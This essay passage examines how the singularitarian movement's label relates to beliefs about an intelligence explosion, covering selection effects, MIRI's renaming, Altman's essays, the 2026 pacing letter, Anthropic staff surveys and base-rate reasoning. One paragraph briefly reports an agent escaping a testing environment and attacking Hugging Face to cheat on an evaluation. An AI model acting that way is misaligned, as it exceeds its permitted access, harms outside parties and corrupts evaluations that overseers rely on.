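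Influence is harder to demonstrate. Worley probably learned his story about ever faster processors from Yudkowsky, but he may have already expected an intelligence explosion and borrowed only the explanation. Vinge is a clearer case. In 1998 a critic, Hanson, persuaded Vinge, the best-known writer on the singularity, to weaken his claim that the future after it is unknowable. So discussion doesn't always push people towards a community's boldest ideas.

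Agreement within a group can rise when doubters leave, even if no one changes their mind. If 60 of a group's 100 members expect an explosion and 30 of the 40 doubters leave, the share who expect one rises from 60% to 86%. Fisher and Severini report that Kurzweil's apparent mysticism about history led some writers to distance themselves from the movement's language, though many of them still expected AI to transform society. If such writers also stopped calling themselves singularitarians, the remaining members would look more united behind Kurzweil, and the group's beliefs about AI would look less distinct from those of outsiders. But Fisher and Severini don't say how many writers distanced themselves, and some may never have called themselves singularitarians.

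Bostrom's *Superintelligence* may be a common cause of membership and beliefs. Sam Altman, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel all endorsed it. None of them is known for calling himself a singularitarian, although Thiel had given money to the Institute. Researchers could compare members and outsiders who had all read the book to find out whether the book or the group mattered more. LessWrong already surveys its readers on how much of Yudkowsky's Sequences they have read. Adding a question about whether they call themselves singularitarians would allow a similar comparison.

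More than one explanation can be true of the same person. Someone might read a book, join a group because of it, and then pick up further beliefs from other members. Researchers can separate these steps only by following people over time. The dated messages in the archives of the Extropian and SL4 mailing lists would allow some of this, because a researcher could compare what someone wrote before and after they began calling themselves a Singularitarian. But the archives leave out everyone who read without posting.

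### The Institute gives up the word

A group can also lose its name while its members' beliefs stay the same. In December 2012 Singularity University, an educational company that Kurzweil had co-founded, acquired the Singularity Summit. MIRI (2013) explained the following month that the Institute had also agreed to change its name so that people wouldn't confuse the two organisations.

The Institute then had to choose a replacement, and its market research showed support for a bland name. Researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also said the name should be very general because an organisation's activities can change. Some supporters might worry that "MIRI" didn't describe the work in detail, but the Institute decided this was an advantage.

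The new name also suited a change in activities. The Singularity Institute had passed its rationality work to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and wanted to concentrate on research. When the renamed institute opened its new website, it wrote that the design reflected a shift from "movement-building" to technical research.

None of these reasons was a change of belief. MIRI told its supporters that its mission was still to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. It had an interest in reassuring them, but it did continue working on how to make superintelligence safe. Counting organisations with "Singularity" in their names would therefore have shown a decline in the movement that hadn't happened.

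The remark about a "partisan" name is also weak evidence of selection. If some researchers would have felt awkward working for the Singularity Institute, those who applied anyway were probably more comfortable with the idea of a singularity than the researchers who might apply to MIRI. The new name could weaken the connection between working there and believing in a singularity, even if no staff member changed their mind. MIRI didn't report how many researchers complained, so the effect may have been small.

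In an earlier notice, the Singularity Institute wrote of a "growing Singularity movement" and quoted the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a critic of the movement. Lanier had written in 2010 that its ideas had "tremendous currency in Silicon Valley" and were guiding principles for many of the most influential technologists. If he was right, the ideas had spread well beyond the people who used the old name by the time the Institute gave it up.

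### The views without the name

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay that never uses the word "singularitarian". He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He said that using AI to speed up AI research was "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though not the same as an AI rewriting its own code without help. He also expected a second loop, in which robots would build more robots, chip factories and data centres.

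Altman's essay combines ideas from all three of Yudkowsky's schools. He wrote that we are "past the event horizon", that AI is starting to improve AI, and that progress follows "one smooth curve". An event horizon in Vinge's sense hides whatever lies beyond it, but Altman used the phrase loosely and went on to predict that people in the 2030s would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes.

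Altman is a singularitarian by most published definitions. He believes in the concept, as Plus required, and has plainly thought about what it means for people's lives. He also seems to fit Yudkowsky's one-sentence definition, since he thinks the future can be vastly better than the present and describes OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company". But a survey based on self-identification would count him as an outsider unless he called himself a singularitarian. The more people like him there are, the smaller the difference such a survey would find between self-identified singularitarians and everyone else.

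The old disagreements also continued after the name fell out of use. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Altman said in July 2026 that "We are now, like, in the singularity", and that Musk wrote much the same. A few days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped from a testing environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, replied that in a singularity an AI would also set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. This agent was trying to complete a task people had given it, and OpenAI could still shut it down.

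Altman and Kurzweil both argue from smooth exponential growth and expect people to merge with machines. Their views are therefore closer than Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests in contrasting Altman's gradual singularity with an unmistakable break in Kurzweil's version. Altman's optimism was more controversial. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine".

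On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

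The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Vinge had given the same reason in 1993 and concluded that a ban would fail, whereas the signatories concluded that everyone needed a way to slow down together.

Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories were asking for ways to coordinate in future, not for an immediate slowdown. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion only 5% likely could therefore have signed, just as people insure houses that they don't expect to burn down. Signing meant supporting the request, so we can't infer from the signatories' agreement what they thought about the singularity, or what colleagues who didn't sign thought about either the request or the singularity.

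People without a history in the movement also wanted to control the pace of AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls Altman a leading proponent of acceleration, but after the Hugging Face attack he said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers who had led the passage of AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree on a common framework for pacing.

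More detailed proposals followed in November 2026. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a wait makes most sense to someone who takes the feedback loop seriously. The same month, The Next Web reported that Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, a condition Yudkowsky had not set in 1999.

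Amodei avoids the movement's style. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a January essay in which he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", but also criticised AI "doomerism" for language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier, but now did most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Someone who watched that happen, as he did, could expect very rapid progress without having read Vinge or Yudkowsky. But many people in the industry had both watched AI improve and read about the singularity, so it is hard to know which influenced their expectations more.

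### A measured gap at one company

Surveys that Anthropic published in October 2026 show that members of a group can have very different expectations from outsiders, but we can infer little about the cause from the size of the gap. The members here are a company's employees, who needn't be singularitarians. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

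The company's staff and the US public broadly agreed on what AI could already do, according to a summary for Korean programmers, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). In August, the company surveyed 1,334 staff from every department, and the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults. Only the public could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. If the share for the Nobel question was in that range, only 31% to 34% of all the adults surveyed said yes, and the real gap between staff and the public was wider than the published one.

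The public's expectations also changed. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen to 44%.

Sacher and colleagues think the gap comes from different experiences of AI. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was very similar. This suggests that staff and the public have much the same theory of how AI affects jobs, but it doesn't explain why they expect such different progress in AI itself.

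The evidence for the role of experience is better. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Someone who works with that many agents may well expect more from the next few years than someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for help with an email.

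But selection would produce the same gap. A person who thinks AI is about to stall has less reason to join Anthropic, and an employee who comes to think so has more reason to leave. Colleagues may also persuade one another, and staff may be inclined to believe in a future that would make their company valuable. The two groups broadly agree about present AI and differ mainly over how fast it will improve, which counts against the idea that staff simply know about abilities the public hasn't noticed.

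Anthropic's staff differ from the average American in education, age and occupation, which may explain part of the gap because the survey didn't adjust for these differences. Programmers at other companies who use AI agents just as heavily would be a better comparison. If they gave nearly the same answers as Anthropic's staff, working at an AI company would explain little of the gap.

Anthropic could learn more by surveying job applicants before making hiring decisions, then surveying the same people a year later. If applicants already expected much faster progress than the public did, selection would explain at least the part of the gap that existed before hiring. If the applicants it hired then raised their expectations more than those it rejected, working there probably changed their minds. The same method would work for a singularitarian organisation that rejected some applicants.

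### From a view back to the label

Even if singularitarians are much more likely than other people to hold a view, that view can be nearly useless for guessing who is a singularitarian. For example, in a hypothetical country of one million people, one person in 1,000 might be a singularitarian, and 60% of singularitarians might expect an intelligence explosion, compared with 5% of everyone else.

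| | Expect an explosion | Don't expect one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularitarians | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,550 | 949,450 | 1,000,000 |

A singularitarian has a 60% chance of expecting an intelligence explosion, twelve times the chance for other people. But singularitarians are so rare that they make up only 600 of the 50,550 people who expect one, or about 1.2%.

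Expecting an explosion does count as evidence of membership, since it raises the chance from 0.1% to 1.2%. The resulting chance also depends on how common singularitarians are in the group. On a mailing list where 30% of subscribers were singularitarians, and where the same 60% of singularitarians and 5% of others expected an explosion, about 84% of those who expected one would be singularitarians. Someone who learned on such a list to identify singularitarians by this view would be right most of the time there, but nearly always wrong in the country as a whole.

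Guessing from people's opinions that they are singularitarians also becomes less reliable as those opinions spread. If 40% of everyone else came to expect an explosion, only about 0.15% of the people who expected one would be singularitarians. Calling Altman or the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" singularitarians because of their opinions is such a guess. It might be right about some of them, but their opinions alone are poor evidence.

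### Judging the argument

Suppose a singularitarian argues that doubling the effort put into AI research more than doubles the results, so progress will accelerate once AIs do the research. Whether this is true depends on how productive research is, not on whether the person making the argument is a singularitarian.

How a singularitarian came to believe a claim doesn't affect the argument for it. Perhaps they picked it up from friends on a mailing list and would have believed something else if they had joined another one. Most people learned from others that the Earth goes round the Sun, and that belief is true. The origin of a belief can show that a person had poor reasons for it, but someone else may have better ones.

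A label matters when we have to take people's word for something. If 100 singularitarians each worked out independently that an intelligence explosion was likely, their agreement would be some evidence that it was. If they all got the idea from one essay, their agreement would be little more evidence than the essay itself. If they joined because they already held the view, their agreement would be as unsurprising as that of people who signed the same petition.

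The same problem affects experts who don't call themselves singularitarians. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set aside Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about when AI would match human intelligence and relied on the expert surveys that Fisher and Severini suspect of singularitarian influence. The more recent survey had a response rate of only 31%, and Bostrom and his co-author Vincent Müller acknowledged that people who already took the subject seriously may have been more likely to reply. If Fisher and Severini are right, the surveys weren't an independent check on Vinge and Kurzweil. That would be a reason to give the experts' dates less weight, but wouldn't show they were wrong.
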